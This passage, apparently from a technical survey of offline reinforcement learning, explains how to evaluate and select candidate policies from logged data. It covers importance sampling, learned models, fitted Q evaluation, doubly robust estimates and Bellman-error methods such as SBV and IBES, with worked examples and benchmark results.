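For example, suppose the behavior policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability, while the candidate chooses A 90% of the time. An episode with two A's has a weight of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and an episode with A and then B has a weight of 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If the first episode returned 1 and the second returned 0, the weighted estimate is 3.24 / 3.60 = 0.9. Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of episodes instead of the total weight. It is unbiased but usually less stable.

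Many value-based algorithms produce a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. An episode's weight falls to zero at the first step where the logged action differs from the policy's. If the behavior policy chose among eight actions at random, a 20-step episode would match a deterministic candidate policy at every step with probability 8⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. A log of 10,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no match, so the estimate would be undefined (0/0).

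The usual remedy is to soften the candidate by evaluating a policy that takes the candidate's action with probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With eight actions and ε = 0.01, each matching step multiplies the weight by 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, and each mismatch by 0.01 / 7 × 8 = 0.011. An episode with one more match than another therefore has 693 times its weight. Among 10,000 random 20-step episodes, the best match usually agrees with the candidate on nine or ten steps. Only a handful of episodes match that often, and they determine nearly the whole estimate, although they differ from the candidate on about half their steps. A larger ε spreads the weight over more episodes but moves the evaluated policy further from the one the practitioner would deploy. Shorter episodes are much easier to match, since three random choices among eight actions all agree with the candidate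 one time in 512.

The behavior policy's probabilities are usually unknown, so the practitioner fits a classifier that predicts the logged action from the state. The same classifier works for all K candidates, so the method takes very little compute. If the logging system recorded the probabilities, it's better to use them. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, discussed below, estimated the probabilities from the log. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true ones and reports more accurate importance sampling and doubly robust estimates. Its candidate policies were also different, so the probabilities may not account for the whole improvement. According to the paper, online shops and music services can easily log these probabilities.

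If the behavior probabilities are correct, importance sampling does not need a state that contains everything relevant to the future, because it uses the observed returns of whole episodes. This may be why it outperformed FQE in Nie and colleagues' sepsis task with hidden variables.

### A learned model of the environment

The model-based approach is to build a simulator from the log and run each candidate in it. Tang and Wiens fit two regression models, one for the expected change in the state, Δ(s, a), and one for the expected reward, r(s, a). Each simulated episode starts from a logged initial state. The candidate chooses an action, the models supply a reward and the next state s + Δ(s, a), and this repeats for H steps. The estimate is the average over initial states of

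r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r(s_H, a_H).

Evaluating every candidate uses the same two models, so only the number of simulated steps grows with K. With 10,000 initial states, 20 steps and 96 candidates, this means simulating 19.2 million steps, with no further training. The practitioner must choose H and can start from the typical length of logged episodes. However, Tang and Wiens point out that a better treatment policy may keep patients alive longer or discharge them sooner, which would change the appropriate H.

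The model typically fails because its errors compound. Its prediction for one step is its input for the next, so a small mistake can carry a simulated patient into states that no real patient was in, where the model is even less accurate. Predicting averages makes this more likely. If a drug restores normal blood pressure in half of the patients and does nothing for the rest, a model that minimizes squared error predicts a pressure halfway to normal for everyone.

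### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns the Q-function of one fixed policy π. It runs the same series of regressions as fitted Q iteration, but with the targets

y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q₍ₕ₋₁₎(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. After H iterations, the estimated return is the average value, under the final Q-function, of the candidate's actions in the logged initial states.

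With continuous actions there are infinitely many a′, so the sum becomes an average over sampled actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* samples 64 actions from the policy for each next state.

FQE uses the policy's own action instead of the maximum, which removes one source of overestimation because the maximum favors actions with inflated estimates. But the candidate policy may have learned to favor such actions during training, so this helps less if FQE uses the same transitions. In the earlier bandit example, a learner picked the bad arm because of one lucky pull, and FQE on the same log would give that arm the same inflated value. A validation set is unlikely to contain a similarly lucky pull of that arm.

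FQE still depends on the values of actions that the log may not contain. For example, if the log holds only one run down the three-cell corridor, and the candidate policy moves down from cell 1 but up from cell 2, the target for the move out of cell 1 is 0.9 × Q(cell 2, up). No logged transition moves up from cell 2, so the candidate's score depends on how the network extrapolates. FQE also inherits the requirement that the function class can represent the successive Bellman backups.

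Training takes most of the computation, because every candidate needs its own sequence of H regressions. The iterations for one candidate must run in order, but different candidates can run in parallel. FQE also has its own network size, learning rate and training length. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that using FQE to select policies leaves these settings untuned, a problem discussed in a section below.

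### The doubly robust combination

A doubly robust estimate starts from a learned value function and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For one episode, it can be written as

V(s₁) + Σ γᵗ⁻¹ w̄ₜ [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the final estimate averages this over episodes. Q is the learned Q-function of the candidate, and V(s) is its average over the candidate's actions in s. The weight w̄ₜ is the product of the first t importance ratios, divided by the average of that product over all episodes.

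The expression in brackets is the TD error for the candidate. If Q is exactly right, the TD errors average to zero and leave V(s₁), even if the weights are wrong. If Q is wrong but the weights are right, the weighted TD errors cancel Q's errors, given enough data. For example, if Q is zero everywhere, the formula becomes a version of WIS that weights each reward separately.

In practice both parts are usually somewhat wrong. The weights are also as unstable as in plain importance sampling, and they multiply every TD error, including the part due to random transitions. A few heavily weighted episodes can therefore make the estimate worse than V(s₁) alone.

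The table compares the costs for 96 candidates and 20 steps, the numbers in Tang and Wiens's main experiment.

| Method | Models to fit | Training runs | Extra settings | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIS | Behavior policy | 1 | ε | A few episodes decide the estimate |
| Learned model | State changes, rewards | 2 | H | Errors compound over the steps |
| FQE | H Q-functions per candidate | 1,920 | H | Wrong values for actions missing from the log |
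| Doubly robust, with FQE | Behavior policy and all of FQE's Q-functions | 1,921 | ε, H | Unstable weights multiply errors in Q |

A doubly robust estimate can also take its values from a learned model, but it needs them at every logged transition, not only at the initial states. The number of simulated futures grows exponentially with H if the softened policy can take any action. Tang and Wiens found this too computationally demanding for their continuous-state experiments.

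### Scores from the training critic

Many algorithms already train a Q-function, or critic, alongside the policy. The score that takes the least extra computation is therefore this critic's value for the policy's actions in the initial states. Paine and colleagues at DeepMind tested this score on ten simulated tasks, ranging from balancing a pole to controlling a 56-joint humanoid from camera images. They trained 256 policies on each task and ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its true return.

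The policies came from three algorithms that update the critic in the same way and differ only in how they use it. Behavior cloning (BC) imitates the logged actions and ignores the critic. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) also imitates logged actions, but gives more weight to those with high Q-values. D4PG maximizes the critic's output without constraining the policy to stay near the logged data.

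The training critic overestimated returns on all ten tasks, most for D4PG, less for CRR and least for BC. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG policies had the highest estimated values and the lowest true returns, so a practitioner who ranked all the candidates by the training critic would have deployed one of the worst.

Paine and colleagues then ran FQE for every policy on the policies' training data. This greatly reduced the overestimation and improved the rankings, though less for D4PG than for the other two algorithms. For BC and CRR, the rank correlation with FQE was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. On the humanoid tasks, FQE still overestimated D4PG considerably, which made it unreliable to rank policies from all three algorithms together.

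This is probably because a policy that stays close to the data chooses next actions similar to logged ones, so FQE rarely has to extrapolate. Practitioners who cannot test policies therefore have a second reason to prefer algorithms that keep policies close to the data, besides the quality of the policies. But ranking policies trained with one algorithm is also easier than choosing between algorithms, because the estimates for different algorithms can be biased by different amounts.

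This limits an argument in *DT²* (2026), which uses differences between FQE estimates as targets for training a simulator. The paper argues that FQE's biases tend to cancel in comparisons between two policies, so the order can be right even if the values are wrong. That holds if the bias is similar for both policies, which would not be the case for a BC policy and a D4PG policy on the humanoid tasks.

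Paine and colleagues also tried ranking policies by the average Q-value over all logged states, which did slightly worse than the value in the initial states, and by the average TD error, which did poorly. A third score, the average Q-value of actions in successful episodes minus the average for all logged actions, also ranked policies less well, even though they chose its threshold for success after seeing which worked best.

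### The sepsis study

Tang and Wiens compared all four OPE methods on simulated sepsis patients. At each step, a policy chooses whether to use each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, so there are eight possible actions. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if they die, and episodes last at most 20 steps. A random policy generated 10,000 episodes for training and 10,000 for validation.

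They trained 96 Q-networks with fitted Q iteration, varying the number of hidden layers (one or two), their width (100 to 1,000 units), the learning rate and the number of iterations (1 to 32). They repeated the experiment ten times with new data and calculated each policy's exact return from the simulator's known probabilities.

FQE ranked the policies best, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. WIS followed with 0.74. Its estimates for policies with a true value above 0 were scattered over almost the whole range from −1 to 1, but it separated those policies well from the ones below 0. The learned model's estimates were poor, with almost every policy scored near 0, but its ranking was still useful, with a correlation of 0.66.

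The doubly robust method reached only 0.64, below both FQE and WIS, the methods it combines. Its regret@1 was sometimes above 0.5, a quarter of the difference in return between certain death and certain survival. Tang and Wiens suggest several causes, including limited data, randomness in the environment and errors in the estimated behavior policy.

All four methods had a regret@5 near zero, so running the top five policies from any of them would have found one about as good as the best. The values from fitted Q iteration itself and the TD error on validation data had correlations below 0.3, and even the best of their top ten policies was much worse than the best overall.

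Some features of the experiment made ranking easier. The random behavior policy covered all the treatments, while a log from real clinicians would not. Rewards also came only at the end of an episode, and a network trained for one iteration learns to predict only immediate rewards. The candidates therefore probably included many weak policies, and it is easier to tell a weak policy from a good one than to rank policies of similar quality.

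### Pruning before FQE

FQE was the most accurate method but also the most expensive. The 96 candidates came from 16 combinations of network and learning rate, each stopped at six points. With saved checkpoints, training them takes 16 × 32 = 512 regressions, while evaluating them with FQE takes 1,920. Tang and Wiens proposed a two-stage method that avoids most of this work:

1. Score all candidates with WIS, which needs only one model.
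2. Keep a subset with the highest scores.
3. Run FQE on the subset and select the candidate with the highest estimate.

Keeping 24 of the 96 candidates reduces the number of FQE regressions from 1,920 to 480. Regret was no higher than with FQE on all 96, and it was lowest for subsets of 24 and 48. Averaging the two methods' scores or ranks gave regret similar to FQE's, but it saves no computation because it requires running FQE on every candidate.

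The method works partly because pruning does not have to be very accurate. Tang and Wiens derive the probability that a random subset contains at least one of the best candidates. If 24 of 96 policies are chosen at random, the chance of keeping at least one of the top five is 77%, and WIS only has to improve on that. However, random pruning keeps the best policy only 25% of the time, so the first stage matters more if one candidate is much better than the rest.

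### How much validation data, and from whom

Tang and Wiens then varied the validation data while keeping the candidates the same. Regret generally fell with more validation episodes, most clearly for FQE. With 1,000 episodes or more, the two-stage method did as well as running FQE on every candidate. With 500 it did worse, probably because WIS was too noisy to prune reliably. Since 1,000 episodes is a tenth the size of their training set, a conventional split can be enough for a problem like this one. Longer episodes, rarer successes or a behavior policy that explores less would require more validation episodes.

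They also replaced the random behavior policy in the validation data with a near-optimal one that took a random action 10% of the time. Regret rose slightly, because the data contained less information about what other treatments would do. In a third version, half the episodes came from each policy. WIS remained accurate, even though it fits a single behavior policy to a mixture of two. The two-stage method did about as well as FQE in both cases.

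The softening parameter ε and the horizon H had moderate effects. WIS had the lowest regret at ε = 0.1, and smaller and larger values made it less reliable. FQE's regret was stable for horizons of 10 steps or more. In a separate test on choosing when to stop training, a horizon of 20 worked best and longer ones did worse, possibly because errors accumulate over more regressions.

These results are encouraging for a problem with short episodes and few actions, but they do not carry over to every problem. The section on when selection fails describes how FQE breaks down on Atari games.

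### The DOPE benchmark

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a common test for OPE methods on harder problems. It provides datasets, between 10 and 96 policies for each task, and each policy's true return, measured over at least 1,000 episodes. The tasks include simulated robots, mazes and a robotic hand that twirls a pen or hammers a nail. Methods don't receive the behavior policy's action probabilities, which may be unavailable in practice if a mixture of learned models and fixed business rules produced the log.

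The benchmark has two parts that differ in coverage. In one, the data come from agents at many stages of online training, and the candidates are policies trained offline on the same data. The data therefore cover a wide range of behavior, and the candidates tend to behave similarly. In the other part, the data come from sources such as human demonstrations, scripted controllers and random exploration, while the candidates come from separate online training and may visit states that the data hardly cover.

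In Tang and Wiens's summary of the results, FQE was consistently best, while the performance of importance sampling and learned models varied with the task and modeling choices. They add that none of the newer methods in the benchmark ranked policies better than FQE, including those that estimate how much more often the candidate policy visits a state than the behavior policy does.

### Comparisons since 2025

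More recent comparisons are less favorable to FQE. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) tested established methods and a new one on three simulated robots from DOPE and two classic control problems. Each task had ten candidate policies, and the robot episodes lasted 768 steps. Each cell shows the rank correlation, then the normalized regret@1.

| Task | FQE | Doubly robust | Importance sampling | Learned model | STITCH-OPE |
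|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.69 / 0.05 | −0.06 / 0.13 | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.76 / 0.11 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.51 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.63 / <0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.03 / 0.36 | −0.48 / 0.37 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.08 |
| Pendulum | 0.89 / 0.03 | 0.72 / 0.08 | −0.60 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.07 | 0.96 / <0.01 |
| Acrobot | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.63 / <0.01 | 0.52 / <0.01 | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.82 / 0.01 |

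FQE ranked policies well on the two control problems but poorly on the robot tasks. The learned model had the highest average correlation of the established methods, 0.57 compared with 0.44 for FQE, but no established method was best on every task. Importance sampling had almost no regret on Acrobot but picked nearly the worst policy on Pendulum.

With ten candidates, ranking them at random would give correlations with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.33, so small differences in the table mean little. FQE's poor results on the robots are still plausible, because each robot's log came from a single mediocre policy, the candidates ranged widely in skill, and the episodes were far longer than in the sepsis study.

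STITCH-OPE is itself a learned model, but it produces short segments of a trajectory instead of single steps. It uses a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, and starts each segment from the last state of the previous one. Segments of eight steps worked best. During generation, the method steers the segments towards actions the candidate policy would take and away from actions typical of the behavior policy. Errors can compound only from one segment to the next, rather than at every step.

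Goli and colleagues also varied the episode length on Hopper from 128 to 1,000 steps. Every method's estimates became less accurate as episodes got longer. STITCH-OPE had the smallest error at every length and FQE the largest. These errors are in the estimated values, not the rankings.

The method's steering can produce trajectories that are impossible in the real environment if the candidate policy often takes actions that the behavior policy never took. Goli and colleagues ran the comparison to support their own method, and they leave open whether its advantage extends beyond robotics. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) also evaluates policies with a learned model and compares it with five classic methods from DOPE, including FQE.

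The type of policy can also rule out some methods. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimates require the probability of each logged action under the candidate policy, which diffusion policies do not readily provide. FQE needs only samples of the policy's actions. When Goli and colleagues used diffusion policies as candidates on the three robots, FQE's rank correlations were 0.35, 0.03 and 0.59, compared with 0.68, 0.47 and 0.75 for a learned model.

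*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a policy decides once which people should receive a treatment under a fixed budget. It compares importance weighting with a regression model that predicts outcomes. With three candidate policies, the regression model picked the best one more often, by 6 to 11 percentage points depending on how the experiment generated its logged data. With seven candidates that were closer in quality, the advantage shrank to between 2 and 4 points. Unlike in reinforcement learning, errors in this problem cannot compound over a sequence of decisions.

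The benchmark's main experiment generated a separate log from each candidate's scores, so its comparison of estimates mixed differences between policies with differences between logs. The benchmark then repeated the comparison with one log for all candidates, as in real selection, and the regression model kept its advantage.

### How applied studies rank policies

Studies of real applications often use several scores, or one that takes little compute. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) evaluates treatment policies with both WIS and FQE, under different trade-offs between survival and a short hospital stay. In one setting, the four highest WIS scores lay between 0.904 and 0.912. One of these four policies imitated the clinicians, and the confidence interval for another was 0.038 wide. These scores can rule out a clearly worse policy, such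 as one that scored 0.664, but they give little reason to prefer one of the top four.

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares the training critic's value in the initial states with the returns in the log. A close match suggests that the critic does not overestimate much. Choosing a policy by this match has a drawback, though, because a policy that improves on the log should have a higher value than the logged returns.

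*From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies offline selection to bus control. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch together, since a late bus finds more passengers waiting and falls further behind. The policy decides how long to hold each bus at a stop to even out the gaps between buses. The method learns from location records of buses that nobody held, treating unusually long travel times as if they were deliberate holds.

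Shen and colleagues followed Paine and colleagues' workflow but skipped FQE. They trained policies with different hyperparameters and ranked them by the critic's average value in the last training epoch. To check the ranking, they ran each policy for 100 episodes in a simulator of a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China. The rank correlation between the critic's values and the true returns was 0.67.

The critics underestimated the returns, whereas those in Paine and colleagues' experiments overestimated them. Shen and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the data, which came mostly from uncontrolled buses with low rewards. The policies fell into two clusters, one that had learned little and one that performed well, and the critic separated them clearly. Much of the correlation may come from this separation, so it is weaker evidence of how well the critic ranks policies within the good cluster.

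Among the five highest-ranked policies, the first left a variation of 125 seconds in the gaps between buses, with an average holding time of 15 seconds. The fourth reduced the variation to 98 seconds with 28 seconds of holding, close to the best policy overall, which reached 96 seconds with the same holding time. Shen and colleagues suggest running the top few policies on successive days and keeping the one that works best. A transit agency can run such trials more easily than a hospital can.

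## Ranking value functions by Bellman error

Ranking by FQE takes a new series of regressions for every candidate. If the candidates come with Q-functions, a practitioner can compare them more directly. Only the optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for every state and action, so the practitioner can measure how badly each candidate violates the equation on held-out transitions and keep the one that violates it least, without estimating any policy's return.

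Any training program can report the mean squared TD error. When transitions are random, however, it is a biased estimate of the mean squared Bellman error, and more data does not reduce the bias.

### The double-sampling problem

In a simple example, an environment has three states and no choices. The start state leads with equal probability to either of two end states and gives no reward. Leaving one end state gives a reward of 0, leaving the other gives 2, and the episode stops. Without discounting, the true value is 1 for the start state and 0 and 2 for the end states. Each episode adds two transitions to the log, one out of the start state and one out of an end state.

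| Values of the start state and the two end states | Squared TD error, start state | Squared TD error, end states | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2 (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 1.5 (wrong) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The true values have a TD error of −1 or +1 on every move out of the start state, because each episode turns out either worse or better than average. The wrong values pull the two end states together, which halves the TD error at the start and adds less squared error at the end than it removes. The wrong values have the lowest possible mean squared TD error, so a selection rule based on TD error would choose them over the true values however long the log is. This mistake can change decisions. An agent choosing between a sure payment of 1.7 and going straight to the better end state should choose the end state, but with the wrong values it would take the payment.

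Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, give the general formula, which holds even with unlimited data:

mean squared TD error = mean squared Bellman error + average variance of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the variance is over the next states and rewards that can follow a given state and action. In the example, the true values have a Bellman error of 0, and the variance term adds 0.5. The wrong values have a mean squared Bellman error of 0.125, because they are off by 0.5 in the end states, and the variance term adds only another 0.125. TD error therefore rewards a candidate for predicting similar values for all the states that might come next, whether or not they are similar.

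The variance term would vanish if the log contained two independent next states for each state and action, because one could then multiply their two TD errors instead of squaring one. For the true values in the start state, the product would be +1 or −1 with equal chance and correctly average to 0. The difficulty of getting the second sample is called the double-sampling problem. A simulator can be reset to produce it, but a patient can't be treated twice from the same moment. The problem disappears in a deterministic environment, where the variance is zero and the TD error equals the Bellman error.

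### Estimating the Bellman error by regression

A regression can separate the Bellman error from the noise in the next state, because the error depends only on the state and action, which can't predict the noise. As in fitted Q iteration, a least-squares fit to the targets r + γ max Q(s′, a′) learns their average for each state and action, which is the Bellman backup. For the wrong values above, the fitted backup is 1 in the start state and 0 and 2 in the end states. Comparing these with the values 1, 0.5 and 1.5 gives the correct error of 0.125.

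Farahmand and Szepesvári built this idea into a selection algorithm, BErMin, in 2011. For each candidate, it fits a regression to predict the candidate's backup, measures the gap between the candidate and that prediction, and adds an upper bound on the regression's error. The bound keeps a badly fitted regression from making a candidate's error look too small. But Zitovsky and colleagues point out that a tight bound of this kind is often impractical to calculate. BErMin also fits its regressions on held-out data that could otherwise train the candidates, and the 2011 paper contained no experiments.

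Zitovsky and colleagues dropped the bound and the separate data. Their method, supervised Bellman validation (SBV), works as follows:

1. Put a random 80% of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Train all the candidate Q-functions on the training set.
3. For each candidate Q, compute the targets r + γ max Q(s′, a′) on the training set and fit a new function B to them.
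4. Tune this regression by its squared error on the validation set.
5. Score the candidate by the average of (Q(s, a) − B(s, a))² on the validation set, and select the candidate with the lowest score.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised validation. It is valid because all the regressions being compared for one candidate predict the same fixed targets, so noise in the targets adds the same amount to each regression's error. That amount varies between candidates, so the validation error can't be used to compare them.

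Training Q and fitting its backup on the same transitions could bias the Bellman error estimate. But in a test on the Atari game Seaquest, a backup network trained on the same data as Q always had a lower validation error than one trained on a separate dataset half the size.

### Tests of supervised Bellman validation

Zitovsky and colleagues first varied the amount of noise in an environment with four states. Selection by TD error got worse quickly as the noise increased, while SBV stayed stable.

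They then chose two control problems with opposite difficulties. In the first, a program balances a bicycle. The transitions have little noise, and a nonzero reward usually comes only after nearly 100 steps. The second simulates a small clinical trial in mobile health, with 30 episodes of 25 steps, frequent rewards and a lot of noise. Only SBV did well on both problems. TD error selected good policies on the bicycle problem and much worse ones in the trial. Weighted importance sampling selected good policies in the trial but did much worse on the bicycle problem, where it gave almost every policy an estimate of zero.

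The largest test used four Atari games with three datasets each. For each dataset, Zitovsky and colleagues trained a shallow and a deep version of DQN and saved 50 checkpoints of each, which gave 100 candidates. The table shows the average true return of the five policies that each method ranked highest, on a scale where 0% is the worst possible choice of five and 100% is the best.

| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
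|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Validation TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

SBV beat TD error on every game, most clearly on Breakout and Seaquest. The comparison with FQE is weaker, because FQE needed so much computation that it ran on only one dataset per game, with one network design. SBV was also slow, taking almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end GPUs, compared with less than ten minutes on the smaller problems. TD error needs no extra training, so it remains attractive where the environment is nearly deterministic.

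Part of the method may be useful even to practitioners who can't run all of it. Zitovsky and colleagues trained four network architectures as Q-networks on Seaquest, and also trained each one to predict the backup of one fixed Q-function. Across all four, lower regression error went with higher return, from the standard DQN network (error 0.097, return 7,169) to the deepest network (error 0.065, return 22,573). One supervised regression per architecture might therefore help to narrow down the choice before any reinforcement learning. The evidence is weak, though, because it covers only four architectures on one dataset, and the returns came from checkpoints that the researchers had selected by running the policies.

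SBV does not currently work for actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy network, and is of limited use for continuous actions. Its Bellman equation takes a maximum over all actions, while the critic in an actor-critic method learns the value of that method's own policy. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest tuning FQE with SBV and then ranking policies with FQE, but doing both could take too much computation.

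### Comparing nested classes on the same targets

If the only question is how large a network to use, a comparison can avoid estimating the Bellman error altogether. Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called ModBE for a nested sequence of classes, in which each class contains all the functions of the one before. It runs as follows:

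1. Train a Q-function with the smallest class, and keep the targets that this function implies.
2. Fit each larger class to exactly the same targets.
3. Compare the losses on held-out data. If any larger class predicts the targets better by more than a set tolerance, reject the current class and return to step 1 with the next one.
4. Otherwise keep the current class.

Both sides of each comparison face the same targets, so the noise contributes equally to both losses and cancels in the difference.

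In the three-state example, suppose the smaller class can't tell the two end states apart, while the larger one can represent any values. The smaller class does best by giving every state a value of 1. This has a TD error of 0 in the start state and of −1 or +1 in the end states, so its mean squared TD error is 0.5. The true values have the same error, so TD error doesn't distinguish the two. ModBE uses the targets implied by the smaller class's values, which are 1 for the start state and 0 and 2 for the end states. The larger class fits these targets perfectly and the smaller one still has a loss of 0.5, so ModBE rejects the smaller class. An even larger class would not improve on the second, so the search stops there.

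The tolerance, which shrinks as the data grow, keeps the algorithm from switching to a larger class that fits better only by chance. Lee and colleagues prove that the return lost by ModBE falls with the sample size n as √(ln|F| / n), where |F| is the size of the smallest Bellman-complete class in the sequence. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this is as good as knowing in advance which class to use. The proof requires data that cover every possible policy. Lee and colleagues also show that no algorithm can give such a guarantee in general if the classes are not nested.

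Their experiments used classes of two-layer networks with between 10 and 50,000 hidden units, trained with DQN. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, ModBE and plain held-out TD error both matched the best width. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, neither matched the best width, but ModBE was clearly better. Random transitions can't explain the difference because MountainCar is deterministic. Lee and colleagues suspect that imperfect optimization made the TD errors misleading. ModBE only selects the size of the class, so the learning rate, the conservative penalty and the length of training must be chosen with another method.

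### Identifiable Bellman error selection

SBV has to predict a candidate's entire backup, which can be as complicated as the value function itself. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, predict only the error. For a good candidate the error is close to zero everywhere, and almost any network can represent that. Their method is called identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES). For each candidate Q, it does the following:

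1. Compute the TD error δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) on every transition.
2. Fit several networks of different sizes to predict δ from s and a on the training data.
3. Keep the network g with the lowest squared error on held-out data.
4. Estimate the candidate's Bellman error as the average of 2g(s, a)δ − g(s, a)² on the training data.

The procedure selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. The expression in step 4 equals δ² − (δ − g(s, a))². Subtracting the part of the squared TD error that g could not predict leaves the predictable part.

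For the true values in the three-state example, δ is −1 or +1 with equal chance in the start state and 0 in the end states. The best prediction is g = 0 in every state, so the estimate is 0. For the wrong values, δ is −0.5 or +0.5 with equal chance in the start state, so g is again 0 there. In the end states, δ is always −0.5 in one and +0.5 in the other, so g equals δ, and each transition from an end state contributes 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. Half of all transitions start in an end state, so the average is 0.125. Both estimates match the correct Bellman errors, and IBES selects the true values.

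The estimate can fail if g is too small or too large. If g could only output one constant for all states, its best constant for the wrong values would be 0 because their errors cancel, so the estimate would be 0 for both candidates. If g could memorize every δ in a log where no state occurs twice, the estimate would be the average of δ², which is the raw TD error, and the wrong values would again rank first. The held-out comparison in step 3 guards against both problems.

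### Experiments with IBES

Liu and colleagues tested these methods on CartPole, the two-link pendulum Acrobot, and a random version of each in which the environment sometimes repeats the agent's last action. They trained the 90 candidates with CQL on 300 episodes, varying the learning rate, network width, penalty strength and number of iterations. They then ranked the candidates using a separate log of about ten to a thousand episodes. They scored each method by regret@1, scaled so that 0 means choosing the best candidate and 1 the worst.

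All the methods based on Bellman error reached about the same regret with large logs, but IBES needed fewer episodes than SBV to reach it in all four environments. A version of IBES that predicted the backup instead of the error lost this advantage, which supports the argument that errors are easier to predict than backups.

They also compared a version of IBES that chose among networks of 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units with versions fixed at 32 or 256. The adaptive version generally did at least as well as either fixed one. With 32 units, IBES performed poorly in the random environments however much data it had, as one would expect if the network is too small to represent the errors of bad candidates. With 256 units, it caught up with the adaptive version as the log grew, so adapting the size mainly reduced the amount of data needed. IBES can choose the size without running a policy, which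 is an advantage over FQE, whose network size is harder to set from a log.

BVFT, an earlier method, also avoids tuning a network. It compares candidates in pairs using functions that are constant within bins, so 90 candidates require thousands of comparisons instead of 90 regressions. In these tests it performed about the same as raw TD error. Halving its theoretical bound on the lost return takes 16 times as many samples, compared with 4 times for ModBE.

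How IBES compared with FQE depended on which policies had produced the log. When the log came from a mixture of all the candidate policies, FQE had very small regret given enough episodes. IBES improved, especially on CartPole, when Liu and colleagues added episodes from a near-optimal policy. IBES also often did better than FQE on small logs.

FQE sometimes greatly overestimated one candidate and ranked it first, while IBES sometimes picked a function that had the smallest Bellman error but not the best policy. Liu and colleagues therefore used FQE to reduce the 90 candidates to ten and IBES to pick one of the ten. This combination did consistently well, and better than either method alone. A candidate that FQE overestimates can still enter the top ten, but it is no longer selected automatically, and IBES no longer has to rank the weak candidates. These logs covered the candidates far better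 than a typical real log would, and the combination did not hold up in a harder test on Atari games, described in the section on when selection fails.

### Conditions on the data and the candidates

Selection by Bellman error requires broader data coverage than FQE does. The log must cover both what the candidates would do and what an optimal policy would do, because the Bellman error measures distance from optimality rather than return. Suppose a large reward lies down a road that appears nowhere in the log. If none of the candidates takes that road, FQE can still rank them correctly. But a Q-function that doesn't account for the reward can satisfy the Bellman equation on every logged transition, so its small error doesn't show how it compares with the best policy.

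The candidates must also include at least one Q-function that is nearly optimal. Liu and colleagues bound the return lost by selecting on Bellman error, with high probability, by

2H √(C (ε₁ + ε₂)),

where H is the number of steps, C is the worst coverage ratio, ε₁ is the smallest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates, and ε₂ is the error in estimating it. More data reduce ε₂ but not ε₁. If H is 20, C is 10, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the best candidate is typically wrong by 0.1 per step, ε₁ is 0.01 and the bound is 12.6 even with unlimited data. The largest possible return is 20, so this guarantees very little. If the best candidate is wrong by only 0.01 per step, the bound falls to 1.3.

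Liu and colleagues show how badly selection by Bellman error can go when none of the candidates is a good Q-function. They compare 100 times the optimal Q-function with the optimal Q-function plus some noise. Multiplying every value by 100 leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so the policy is still optimal. But the rewards are not multiplied, so the Bellman error is 99 times the expected reward.

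In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the function 100Q* has a Bellman error of 99 for moving down from cell 3 and no error anywhere else. Suppose a second candidate equals Q* except that, in cell 2, the value of moving down is 0.8 instead of 0.9 and the value of moving up is 0.83 instead of 0.73. Its mean squared Bellman error over the six entries of the table is about 0.005, against more than 1,600 for 100Q*. But an agent that acts greedily on the second candidate moves up from cell 2 and back down from cell 1, so it moves between these two cells forever and never collects the reward. Selection by Bellman error picks this policy over the greedy policy of 100Q*, which is optimal. If Q* itself were among the candidates, it would have an error of 0 and be selected.

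Zitovsky and colleagues found the same pattern with 30 candidates in their four-state environment. They called a Bellman error high if it exceeded that of the zero function. Among the candidates with high errors, the one with the smallest error had a return of 0.185, although another reached 0.953. Once candidates with low errors were included, the top choices were all close to optimal. Selection by SBV was also poor on Atari when all the candidates came from the shallow networks, whose errors were large at every checkpoint.

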